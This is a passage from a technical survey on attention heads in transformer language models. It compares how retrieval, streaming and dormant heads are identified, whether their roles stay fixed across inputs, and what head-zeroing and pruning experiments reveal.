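Engineers were already relying on fixed roles to save memory. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave each head, or each group of heads that share keys and values, a gate between 0 and 1. The gate mixes the head's normal output with the output it would produce if it could attend only to sinks and recent tokens. They froze the model's weights and trained the gates on long texts containing ten passkeys. The training rewarded low gate values as long as the model's internal result stayed close to the original. Heads whose gates stayed high kept full attention on every later input, and the rest lost access to the middle of the text.

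A version of Llama-2-7B with full attention in only a quarter of its heads, and a version of Llama-3-8B with full attention in half, did about as well on the needle test as with full attention in every head. The Llama-3-8B version did so on texts of up to about a million tokens. Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with half its heads restricted, and 79.38% without the restriction. The MMLU result is less informative about fixed roles because the restricted heads could still attend to the first 32 and the latest 128 tokens, which make up a large part of a short question.

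These shares are much higher than the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found because the criterion is broader. DuoAttention treats a head as a retrieval head if restricting it noticeably changes the model's output, whether or not it copies anything. A streaming head is still active, and may do essential work on the latest few words without using the middle of a long document.

The results also depend on how each method assigns the roles. In the LongBench comparison by Yang and colleagues, DuoAttention's split gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 27.54, only slightly better than a random choice of heads and well below the 34.95 from effective rank. Both methods assume fixed roles but evidently assign them differently.

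### Having a role and acting on it

Wu and colleagues also measure activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token of the needle. The table compares it with the retrieval score for three imaginary heads, each tested four times with a ten-token needle.

| Head | Tokens copied in each test | Retrieval score | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 9, 7 | 0.75 | 1 |
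| B | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All three would count as retrieval heads. Head C has a higher score than head B, but it copied nothing in three of the four tests.

In the 80,000-token version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied something in every context tested. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 13.) In Yi-6B-200K, 36 heads had a frequency of 1. The weaker retrieval heads were active only in some contexts, or only for part of a needle, such as "in Dolores Park".

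The 12 heads are about 1% of those in Llama-2-7B, and even they may not be active all the time. Every test contained a needle and a question about it, so there was always something to copy. The results do not show what these heads do on text that comes without a question, such as a chapter of a novel.

Retrieval heads can also be idle when there is something to copy. In some of Wu and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct made up an answer even with no heads masked. In those cases, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, as dormant heads do. The masking experiments make it plausible that the retrieval heads' inactivity caused the made-up answers, but an earlier part of the model may have failed first and left the heads without a usable query.

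The same head can copy nothing in one context and most of the needle in another, which counts against the strict version of the fixed-role view. So a head that is idle on a short prompt may well be needed on a longer one. The weaker version could still be true, but it is hard to distinguish from the active-dormant account, which also allows a head to have one function and perform it only on some inputs.

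A head whose average role is stable may still not act on every input. A head with a retrieval score of 0.2 might copy a fifth of each needle, or it might copy one needle in five completely and none of the others. Averaging over whole answers also hides changes within them. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set of heads doing the copying changes from one generated token to the next.

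## The view that each context selects its own working heads

On the third view, the current context selects the working heads. Lin and colleagues report that the heads that copy change from one generated token to the next. If so, a list of working heads may go out of date within a single answer. This view is much like the active-dormant account, in which heads also switch on and off. How far it differs from the view that heads have fixed roles depends on whether each context selects from the whole model or from the same small pool of heads.

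### Choosing heads for each input

An early version of the idea came from work on making models faster. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran each input twice through OPT, a family of open models with up to 175 billion parameters. The first run recorded which heads and MLP neurons produced large outputs, and the second used only those. The model's predictions stayed about the same, although the second run left out up to 80% of the heads on average. The heads kept varied with the input, so this is different from permanently deleting 80% of them.

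The dispensable heads in OPT were not necessarily attending to a sink. In one example from Liu and colleagues, such a head spread its attention fairly evenly over the sentence. Its output may be small because the value vectors largely cancel out.

In *ShadowLLM*, Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024) ranked the heads of OPT-1.3B by importance on 5,000 inputs from seven tasks. The ranks changed considerably between inputs, especially in early and late layers. Ranks can exaggerate such changes, because heads of nearly equal importance easily swap places. But adapting the selection to each input also improved accuracy. When they removed half of OPT-13B, it answered 61.2% of questions correctly if a predictor chose which parts to keep for each input, and 55.3% if they kept the same parts for every input. The full model scored 58.3%. They removed MLP neurons as well as heads, so only some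 of the difference may come from the heads.

### Copying heads from one token to the next

Lin and colleagues looked at individual generation steps, each of which produces one token. They used a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test in which the needle gives a "magic word", a random string of letters and digits that the model cannot have memorized. Using the criterion of Wu and colleagues, they counted a head as active at a step if it copied a token of the needle. They gave each head a score of 0 or 1 at each step and did not average the scores over the needle.

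The table shows their results for five models. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The fixed top 20 are the heads that copy most often across many samples.

| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
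| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, almost a quarter of all heads copied something at least once, though only about 13 did so at a typical step. With 13 heads active at each step, an overlap of 0.28 means that five or six stay active from one step to the next and the rest are replaced by other heads.

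Some of this turnover comes from changes in the number of active heads, which has a standard deviation of 7.69 in Llama-3.1-8B. If 8 heads are active at one step and 16 at the next, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 8 remain active.

### A stable pool behind the changes

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with longer fixed lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell from 0.35 with the top 20 to 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.12 with the top 100. They took this as evidence that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger pool, and wrote that the heads remain "largely uncovered even by broader static selections".

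The overlap figures are evidence against the view that each context selects its own working heads, because nearly all the active heads are on the list of 100. If 13 heads are active, the Jaccard index cannot exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. The average for the top 100 is 0.1236, which is close to that maximum. The two sets together always contain at least 100 heads, so this average implies that, on average, at least 12.36 of the 12.97 active heads are on the list.

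The next table shows the results of this calculation for all five models. The calculation assumes that the average overlap and the average number of active heads were computed over the same steps.

| Model | Active heads per step | In the top 20, at least | In the top 50, at least | In the top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
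| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

In four of the models, at least 95% of the active heads at an average step come from the same 100 heads, and in Qwen3-8B at least 89% do. These 100 heads make up between 6% and 15% of each model's total. This suggests that each step selects from a stable pool, at least on this task, though a different task might use a different pool.

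The heads outside the pool are numerous but rarely active. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 of them copied a token at least once, yet together they account for at most 0.6 active heads per step. On average, each copies a token less than once in 200 steps.

Someone who catalogues heads from a few short answers would find most of the pool but could easily miss heads that matter on rare occasions. An average head in the pool copies at about 12% of steps. If steps were independent, it would have roughly a 73% chance of copying at least once in ten steps, compared with about 4% for an average head outside the pool.

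### What happens without the active heads

Lin and colleagues argue that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. To test this, they let Llama-3.1-8B compute each token normally, discarded the token, identified the heads that had copied it, and masked those heads while the model computed the token again. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. Masking the active heads destroyed accuracy at nearly all haystack lengths and needle positions, while masking the comparison heads caused failures at only some of them.

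The design favours a large effect because, at each step, the experimenters identify the heads that are attending to the right answer and remove exactly those. Masking about 13 heads from the top of the fixed list leaves some of the active ones in place, so it should do less damage even if the same 100 heads do nearly all the copying on every input. Bayram's experiment with OLMo-2-7B showed that removing a large part of the fixed pool can be just as harmful.

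The scoring also magnifies small errors, because an answer with a single wrong character counts as completely wrong. If the magic word takes 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it reproduces the whole string only about 36% of the time.

In a follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues masked between 5 and 20 of the active heads per step and looked for heads that started copying only when those were masked. At the step where this effect was strongest, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads came from the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell, from 100% with no masking to zero with 20 heads masked. So the model has backup heads, many of them among its usual retrieval heads, but they can't make up for the loss of all the others.

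### Predicting which heads will be active

The active heads can be predicted, so their selection is not just noise. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to identify the active heads from the model's final hidden state, the vector that the last layer produces for the latest token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 83% of the heads that the probe picked were active, and it picked about 84% of all the active heads.

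The probe shows that the selection follows a pattern, but the final hidden state is computed after all the heads have run, so it already contains their effects. Lin and colleagues also searched for the combination of hidden-state features that correlates best with a combination of head activities. The correlation was 0.97 for head activities at the same step, 0.93 for those one step later and 0.92 for those two steps later. They interpret this as a sign of internal planning. A simpler explanation is that the hidden state indicates whether the model is in the middle of copying a string, which would be enough to predict that many of the same heads will be needed at the next token.

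They then tested whether the changing selection helps in practice on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Here a head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the supporting facts, leaving out sinks and recent tokens. The model was given only the passages that five selected heads attended to most. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.56 when the probe selected the heads at each retrieval step, compared with 0.51 for five fixed retrieval heads, about 0.37 for random heads and 0.33 without any passages.

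Knowing which heads usually retrieve therefore helped more than knowing which to use at a particular moment. In three other models, the advantage of changing the selection was less than 0.02, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads scored higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. When Lin and colleagues used ten heads instead of five in Llama-3.1-8B, all the head-selection methods, including the random ones, scored between 0.37 and 0.39.

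### Heads that change type between inputs

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, report that heads can also change type from one text to another. They introduce EntropyInfer, a method that speeds up long inputs by giving each head a different amount of computation. It relies on the entropy of a head's attention at each query position,

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij},$$

which is zero if all the attention goes to one place and increases as it spreads out. They divide the input into segments and call a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds 0.00001 in any segment, and dynamic otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads were rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system has to classify the heads anew for each input.

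They show this in a heat map but don't count the heads that changed, so the size of the effect is unclear. The threshold is also so low that a head stays below it only by putting all but about a millionth of its attention in one place. A single segment above the threshold makes a head dynamic, and a longer input has more segments that could exceed it.

Xu and colleagues estimate the entropy from attention between blocks of tokens, because calculating it from the real attention weights would take too long. They represent each block by the largest and smallest values in its queries and keys. These extremes can give higher scores than any actual pair of tokens, which could make attention look more concentrated than it is. Near-zero entropy also doesn't show whether a head is idle.

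*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found more stability. It classifies heads by where they attend, for instance to the first token, the preceding token or an earlier occurrence of the current one. Across different draws of inputs, 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label. Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-offs between classes, since halving or doubling them changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

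A head can attend to different positions without changing its role. *LoopServe* (2025) reports that the most important positions for a head differ between inputs, and even between two segments of the same input. A head with a fixed role would show this pattern if the relevant words were in different places.

### Heads that hardly respond to content

Some heads seem to attend in nearly the same way whatever the text contains. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models halfway, found the heads whose attention weights varied least between inputs, and fixed those weights at roughly their average values for the rest of training. These heads could still pass on different information, because their value vectors still depended on the text.

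Fixing 25% of the heads increased perplexity by only 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% in one with a billion. The fixed heads tended to be in early layers and to spread their attention widely. At least in the smaller model, they still had some use, since removing them completely did more harm than fixing them after the same amount of training.

Context plays little part in selecting such heads. This result is weaker than it looks, though, because the rest of the model could adapt during the second half of training. Fixing random heads instead nearly doubled the increase in perplexity, but the increase was still small. Larger models that are not retrained may depend more on heads that respond to the input.

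### The same heads doing different work

Context can also change what a head does without changing which heads are active. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about arrows between points A, B and C, and instructed them to determine either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether an arrow leads directly from A to C.

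Mohapatra and Bassett then slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct one more than doubled the influence of an early head on a later one, even though the heads were the same under both instructions.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, researchers changed the task without changing the text, using a simpler pair of instructions that asked about either the first or the second fact. They added the average difference between the two instructions to the model's internal vectors. The model then answered as if it had received the other instruction, and the same heads responded to a different fact. A catalogue that only lists these heads as active would not show this change. The change did not require a longer context, since the prompts were only a few sentences long.

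### Labelling a head at every query

Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, give the clearest evidence on how selection works in long texts. They ask at each query whether a head needs distant text or could manage with a local window $W$, which consists of the first 16 and the latest 112 tokens. They call the head local at that query if

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in W} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}} \ge 0.6 ,$$

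that is, if at least 60% of its attention falls within the window, and long-context otherwise. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to recent tokens and 0.3 to the middle of the text. It is local, with 0.7 in the window. If the share of the first token drops to 0.3 at the next query and the middle receives 0.5, the head becomes long-context. Like a streaming head, a local head is not necessarily idle.

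In Llama-3-8B, some heads were local at more than 95% of queries, others were local at fewer than half, and a third group switched between local and non-local behaviour. Donhauser and colleagues restricted local heads to the window and tested the model on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks. With one fixed list of local heads, they could restrict between 60% and 70% of heads before performance dropped. When they relabelled the heads at every query, they could restrict about 90%. They chose the fixed list using the test prompts themselves, so the comparison is fair to it.

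These figures suggest that 30% to 40% of heads need distant text at some point, but only about 10% need it at any one time. As with the copying heads, the heads that need it seem to come from a stable pool. Donhauser and colleagues ranked the heads by how often they were local, and the rankings from different tasks were highly correlated.

Finding the labels this way requires calculating all the attention scores, which saves no time. Donhauser and colleagues therefore developed an estimate that uses only the scores within the window and the average properties of distant keys. If distant scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the contribution of $N$ distant tokens to the denominator is about

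$$N\, e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} .$$

The estimate beat a fixed list in most tests. Surprisingly, it was more reliable when the key statistics came from a text of random words than when they came from the actual prompt. Whether a head attends to distant tokens therefore seems to depend largely on its current query and the nearby tokens, and less on the content of the distant text.

The formula also shows how length alone can change a head's label. A head with 80% of its attention in the window when there are 2,000 distant tokens would have only about 33% there with 16,000, provided the scores keep the same distribution, and would then be labelled a long-context head.

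Yet a long text does not necessarily make heads attend to its distant parts. Donhauser and colleagues took long prompts from a RULER question-answering task and replaced the question with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, which the model can do without the text. Far fewer heads were long-context, and beyond the first layer almost all heads were local throughout. This result comes from a single request, but the prompts were nearly as long as before, so the difference must come from what the model had to do with the text. An experiment that lengthens a prompt with irrelevant text may therefore find few heads that attend to that text, even if many would do so to answer a question about it.

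## Which measure shows that a head is inactive

Donhauser and colleagues labelled heads by where their attention goes, Lin and colleagues by whether they copy a token, and Guo and colleagues by how much they add to the residual stream. These criteria can give different labels to the same head. A head with 60% of its attention on the first token may still add a lot to the residual stream from the other 40%, and a head with no attention on the first token may add nothing. Some of the disagreement between the three views could therefore come from the measures rather than the models.

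### Attention weights are only part of the output

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made the early case for measuring both. They wrote what a head adds at position $i$ as

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O ,$$

where $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector and $W_O$ is the head's part of the output projection. They then measured the norm, or length, of each term $a_{ij} f(x_j)$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of only 0.1 contributes more, 0.2, if its vector has length 2.

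Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. Separators and punctuation again received very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. These results support Clark and colleagues' "no-op" explanation, which the weights alone could not establish.

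BERT's vectors for common words are also shorter than those for rare words, a pattern that can't be seen in the attention weights. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06.

This method measures how much each token contributes to a head's output. Adding up the contributions gives an upper limit on the length of the whole output:

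$$\lVert o_i \rVert \;\le\; \sum_j a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert .$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to explain why attending to tokens with tiny value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. A head's output can also be small when the individual contributions are large, because they can cancel. The most direct test of whether a head adds anything is therefore the length of its output.

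### Six scores and the heads they misjudge

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, the first version of their paper on inactive heads, compared first-token weight with a score based on output norms. The later version compares six basic scores. For a text of $T$ tokens, they are:

| Score | Formula | Sign of inactivity |
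|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i a_{i1}$ | high |
| Attention entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$ | low |
| First-token value norm | $\lVert v_1 \rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ | low |
| Last-token output norm | $\lVert o_T \rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert$ | low |

Each score also has a normalized version, which divides it by the average for all heads in the same layer. That makes 12 scores. If $n_h$ is the average output norm of head $h$ in a layer with $H$ heads, the normalized version is the relative output norm:

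$$r_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} n_k} .$$

The next table shows how these scores can conflict for six hypothetical heads, each measured at the last token of a 1,001-token sequence. Ordinary value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, and tiny ones have length 0.05. Heads A, B, C and F each put 95% of their attention on one token and spread the rest evenly over the others.

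| Head | First-token weight | Entropy | First-token value norm | Average value norm | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attends to a sink at the first token | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B: attends to a sink at the second token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| C: attends to one relevant token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| D: attends equally to all tokens | 0.00 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
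| E: 60% on the first token, 40% on a relevant one | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F: attends to one relevant token, but all its value vectors are tiny | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Heads C and E add a substantial amount, and the other four add almost nothing. First-token weight identifies only head A among the four idle heads, and it makes head E look more idle than the other three. Head B is a realistic case. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, on one multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5-7B used the second token as its sink, while Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B had two sinks and divided their attention between them once the second appeared.

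Low entropy identifies idle heads wherever their sink is, but it doesn't distinguish head A from head C, which could be a retrieval head attending to exactly the right token. Head D has the highest entropy, so it would look the most active by this measure, although its value vectors cancel out almost completely.

The first-token value norm correctly picks out head A, but it also picks out heads C and E, which have an equally small first value vector but attend to other tokens. It is particularly unsuitable for studying context because the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If every input starts with the same token, the score is always the same and can't show a head becoming active. The average value norm picks out head F, which can't produce a large output whatever it attends to, but misses A, B and D.

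The output norm classifies all six heads correctly, but only because the table covers a single position. Suppose a head's output has length 10 at one token in a hundred and 0.05 at the others. Its average output norm is about 0.15, so it would seem inactive in a layer where the typical average is 1. Yet the active-dormant account describes this kind of head, which contributes strongly at a few tokens and little at the rest. The last-token output norm identifies a head that adds nothing at the point where the model gives its answer. It misclassifies a head that contributed earlier in the text, for instance by marking which word a pronoun refers to, if other heads then use that result.

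Dividing by the layer average accounts for differences in typical output size between layers, but it also introduces errors. If every head in a layer has an output norm of 0.01, each has a relative output norm of 1 and none counts as inactive. Conversely, if 31 heads have an output norm of 1 and one head has 100, the layer average is about 4.1, so the 31 ordinary heads have relative output norms of about 0.24.

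Other researchers have used variants of these scores. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the average output norm as a head's contribution. It credits Kobayashi and colleagues, who included the projection, but it measures the output before the projection. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) counts a head as active at a token if its output norm exceeds the median over all heads, layers and tokens in a training set. Because this makes half of the head-token pairs in that set active by definition, the rule can show that one input activates more heads than another, but not how many heads are inactive.

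*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) replaces entropy with a score based on gradients, which indicate how much small changes to a head's query, key and value matrices would change the model's output. It removes the lowest-scoring head and recalculates the scores after each removal, because a head can become more important once another head with a similar function is gone.

### Counting sink heads in a whole model

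Gu and colleagues wanted a single number for a model rather than a score for each head. If $\alpha^{l,h}$ is the first-token weight of head $h$ in layer $l$, their metric for a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads is

$$\text{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{L H} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big(\alpha^{l,h} > \epsilon\big) .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false, so the metric is the share of heads whose first-token weight exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value. They wanted a strict threshold that did not make the metric too sensitive to input length, because the metric falls more sharply on longer inputs when the threshold is higher. They advise using inputs of the same length, such as 64 tokens, for all comparisons.

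Part of this sensitivity is arithmetic. A head that divides its attention equally among all available tokens gives the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. These weights average 0.34 over eight tokens, 0.07 over 64 and 0.004 over 2,048. On an eight-token prompt, such a head would count as a sink head, even though it treats the first token like any other. Measuring all models at 64 tokens avoids this problem and makes them comparable, but the result describes their behaviour only at that length.

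The metric was designed to detect sinks, and using it to count inactive heads greatly overstates their number. A head just above the threshold still places about 70% of its attention on other tokens. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads exceed the threshold, but in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 17% of heads at a time before accuracy on a standard test dropped by more than 1%.

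### Zeroing the heads that each score selects

That figure comes from the broadest comparison of activity scores so far. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. At each forward pass, they scored the heads, zeroed the output at all positions of every head whose score was beyond a threshold, and recorded the model's answer. They tried seven thresholds for each of the 12 scores, zeroing up to 30% of heads, and also zeroed random heads for comparison.

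The zeroed heads could therefore differ between questions, but in the first version of the study, 46 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were dormant on 95% of questions.

The best score for each model, excluding first-token weight, identified an average of 12.18% of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the unmodified model's. First-token weight identified only 4.61%. Relative output norm was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. First-token weight was best for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, though never by much more than one percentage point.

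They repeated the test on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. The table gives the average share of heads they could zero within the same 1% limit, and the number of models for which each of the two main scores ranked first.

| Benchmark | First-token weight | Best other score for each model | Models where relative output norm was best | Models where first-token weight was best |
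|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% | 7 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The averages exaggerate the advantage of output norms in two ways. First, they compare first-token weight with whichever of 11 other scores does best on each model, and that score is chosen and evaluated on the same questions. Second, four of the 14 models are versions of OLMo-2-7B at different stages of training, and first-token weight does especially badly on them, probably because of their additional sink. Without these four, the difference in MMLU averages is smaller but still clear, with 10.3% for the best other score and 5.9% for first-token weight.

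The position of the sink cannot fully explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B mainly uses the first token as its sink, yet relative output norm identified 17.11% of its heads as removable, about twice the 8.56% identified by first-token weight. First-token weight also gave erratic results. On PIQA, it identified no removable heads in Llama-3.1-8B but 31.30% in the instruction-tuned version. The small number of thresholds may explain some of this variation. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the thresholds needed for relative output norm also varied less between datasets.

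The scores mostly select different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a Jaccard index of at most 0.58 between any two scores' selections, which means that two equally large selections would share at most about 73% of their heads. First-token weight selected fewer than one in five of the heads that each other score selected, except for its own normalized version, where it selected 61%. Studies that identify inactive heads by first-token weight are therefore largely describing different heads from studies that use output norms.

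Some of the heads that they classified as inactive in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct were making sizeable contributions that the model could do without on MMLU. Nearly 20% of the model's heads could be zeroed, but selecting even 15% by relative output norm required a threshold of 0.457. A head just below this threshold has an average output almost half as large as is typical for its layer.

### Including the output projection

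Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the head output $o_i$ before the output projection. This can affect which heads appear inactive, because the projection may shrink a long output to almost nothing or lengthen a short one, and only the projected vector enters the residual stream. They left the projection out because it mixes all the heads' outputs, so contributions from different heads can cancel. Each head's part of the projection can still be applied separately, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked whether this changes their results. The table shows the share of heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

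| Score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | 1.01% | 5.67% | 1.25% | 2.64% |
| Relative output norm, before projection | 10.97% | 7.29% | 7.54% | 8.60% |
| Relative output norm, after projection | 9.88% | 5.95% | 9.04% | 8.29% |

Both versions do better than first-token weight, but neither is consistently better than the other. The choice between them affects only which heads the score selects. Zeroing a head has the same effect with either version, because the projection of a zero vector is zero. The check covers only three models.

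### A case for first-token weight

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reaches a more favourable conclusion about first-token weight. It reports that removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B affected MMLU accuracy least when the head had a high first-token weight. The effects of removing heads with a low first-token weight varied more, and some removals caused noticeable drops.

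It then permanently removed the heads with the highest first-token weight. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the average score of Gemma-3-4B on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. An established pruning method based on the size of the model's weights reduced the score to 0.543, and another that also uses the model's activations reduced it to 0.594.

These results do not contradict Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, because the paper does not compare first-token weight with output norms. A high first-token weight may be a reasonable sign that a head is dispensable, even if many idle heads lack it. The single-head experiments also suggest that a low first-token weight is a poor guide to whether a head is needed, since many heads with low weights were dispensable too.

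### What ablation can and cannot show

If zeroing a head makes the model perform worse, the model relied on that head's output. If performance doesn't change, the head may still have been active, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer causes another to make up for some of the loss, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of the network during training.

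*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when one head's output is replaced. It compared the head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the change in that score when the head's output was replaced by its output on another text. If a head directly adds 2 to the score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.5. In Pythia-1B, the rest of the model partly compensated for many heads in later layers. The measurements used the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, so a head can seem dispensable even where it contributes most.

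A very small output and a harmless ablation together are better evidence that a head is inactive than either is alone. A head with a small output can still be important, and zeroing an active head may change nothing if the rest of the model compensates. Compensation is a less likely explanation when the head's output was very small, because there was little to compensate for. This argument is weaker for heads close to a threshold such as 0.457.

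A small output may still matter, because a later layer may respond more strongly to a short vector in one direction than to a much longer one in another. The relative output norm also compares a head only with other heads in its layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites earlier work showing that in deeper layers of common transformer designs, each addition is smaller relative to the residual stream. An average-sized output in a late layer could therefore have less influence than a below-average one in an early layer.

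Multiple-choice accuracy is too coarse to detect many of these effects. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong answers 0.1. If zeroing heads lowers the right answer to 0.4 and raises each wrong one to 0.2, the model is much less certain but its accuracy is unchanged. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* shows that the choice of test can reverse a comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a pruning ratio of 25%, removing heads by first-token weight raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, while the activation-based method raised it only to 10.75. However, the activation-based method had a lower average multiple-choice score, 0.572 compared with 0.631.

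The difference is even larger when the model has to write out its answer. When 12.5% of heads were removed by first-token weight, Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice average barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. The other models lost less on GSM8K. Gemma-3-12B, for example, fell from 0.715 to 0.667. The heads were chosen by their first-token weight on MMLU questions, so some that were idle there may have been needed for written reasoning. Small errors can also accumulate over a long answer.

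The comparison of 12 scores did not test generation because, according to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, zeroing one wrongly identified head could ruin everything the model writes afterwards. The first version of their study included a smaller generation test on GSM8K, with three models and two scores. Using relative output norm, they could zero 26.8% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 16.0% in OLMo-2-7B and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using first-token weight, they could zero 16.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other two.

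Removing heads harmed these models much less than permanent removal harmed Qwen3-4B, which suggests that selecting heads anew for each input helps. But the two experiments also used different models and partly different scores, so they don't isolate the reason for the difference.

The best measure also depends on what the researcher plans to do with the heads. When Li and colleagues held the attention patterns of some heads fixed, the size of a head's projected output predicted the immediate damage relatively poorly. How much a head's pattern varied between inputs was a better guide to which heads to hold fixed during training, but they caution that low variation is not a general criterion for removing heads.

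## What happens to the same heads as the input grows

First-token weight and relative output norm are both averages over all positions in a text, which complicates any experiment on length. If a head looks less idle in a 500-token text than in a 50-token one, the longer text may contain something the head responds to. But the score can also change because the average covers more positions, or because the softmax divides attention among more tokens.

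### Adding text at the end and adding it in front

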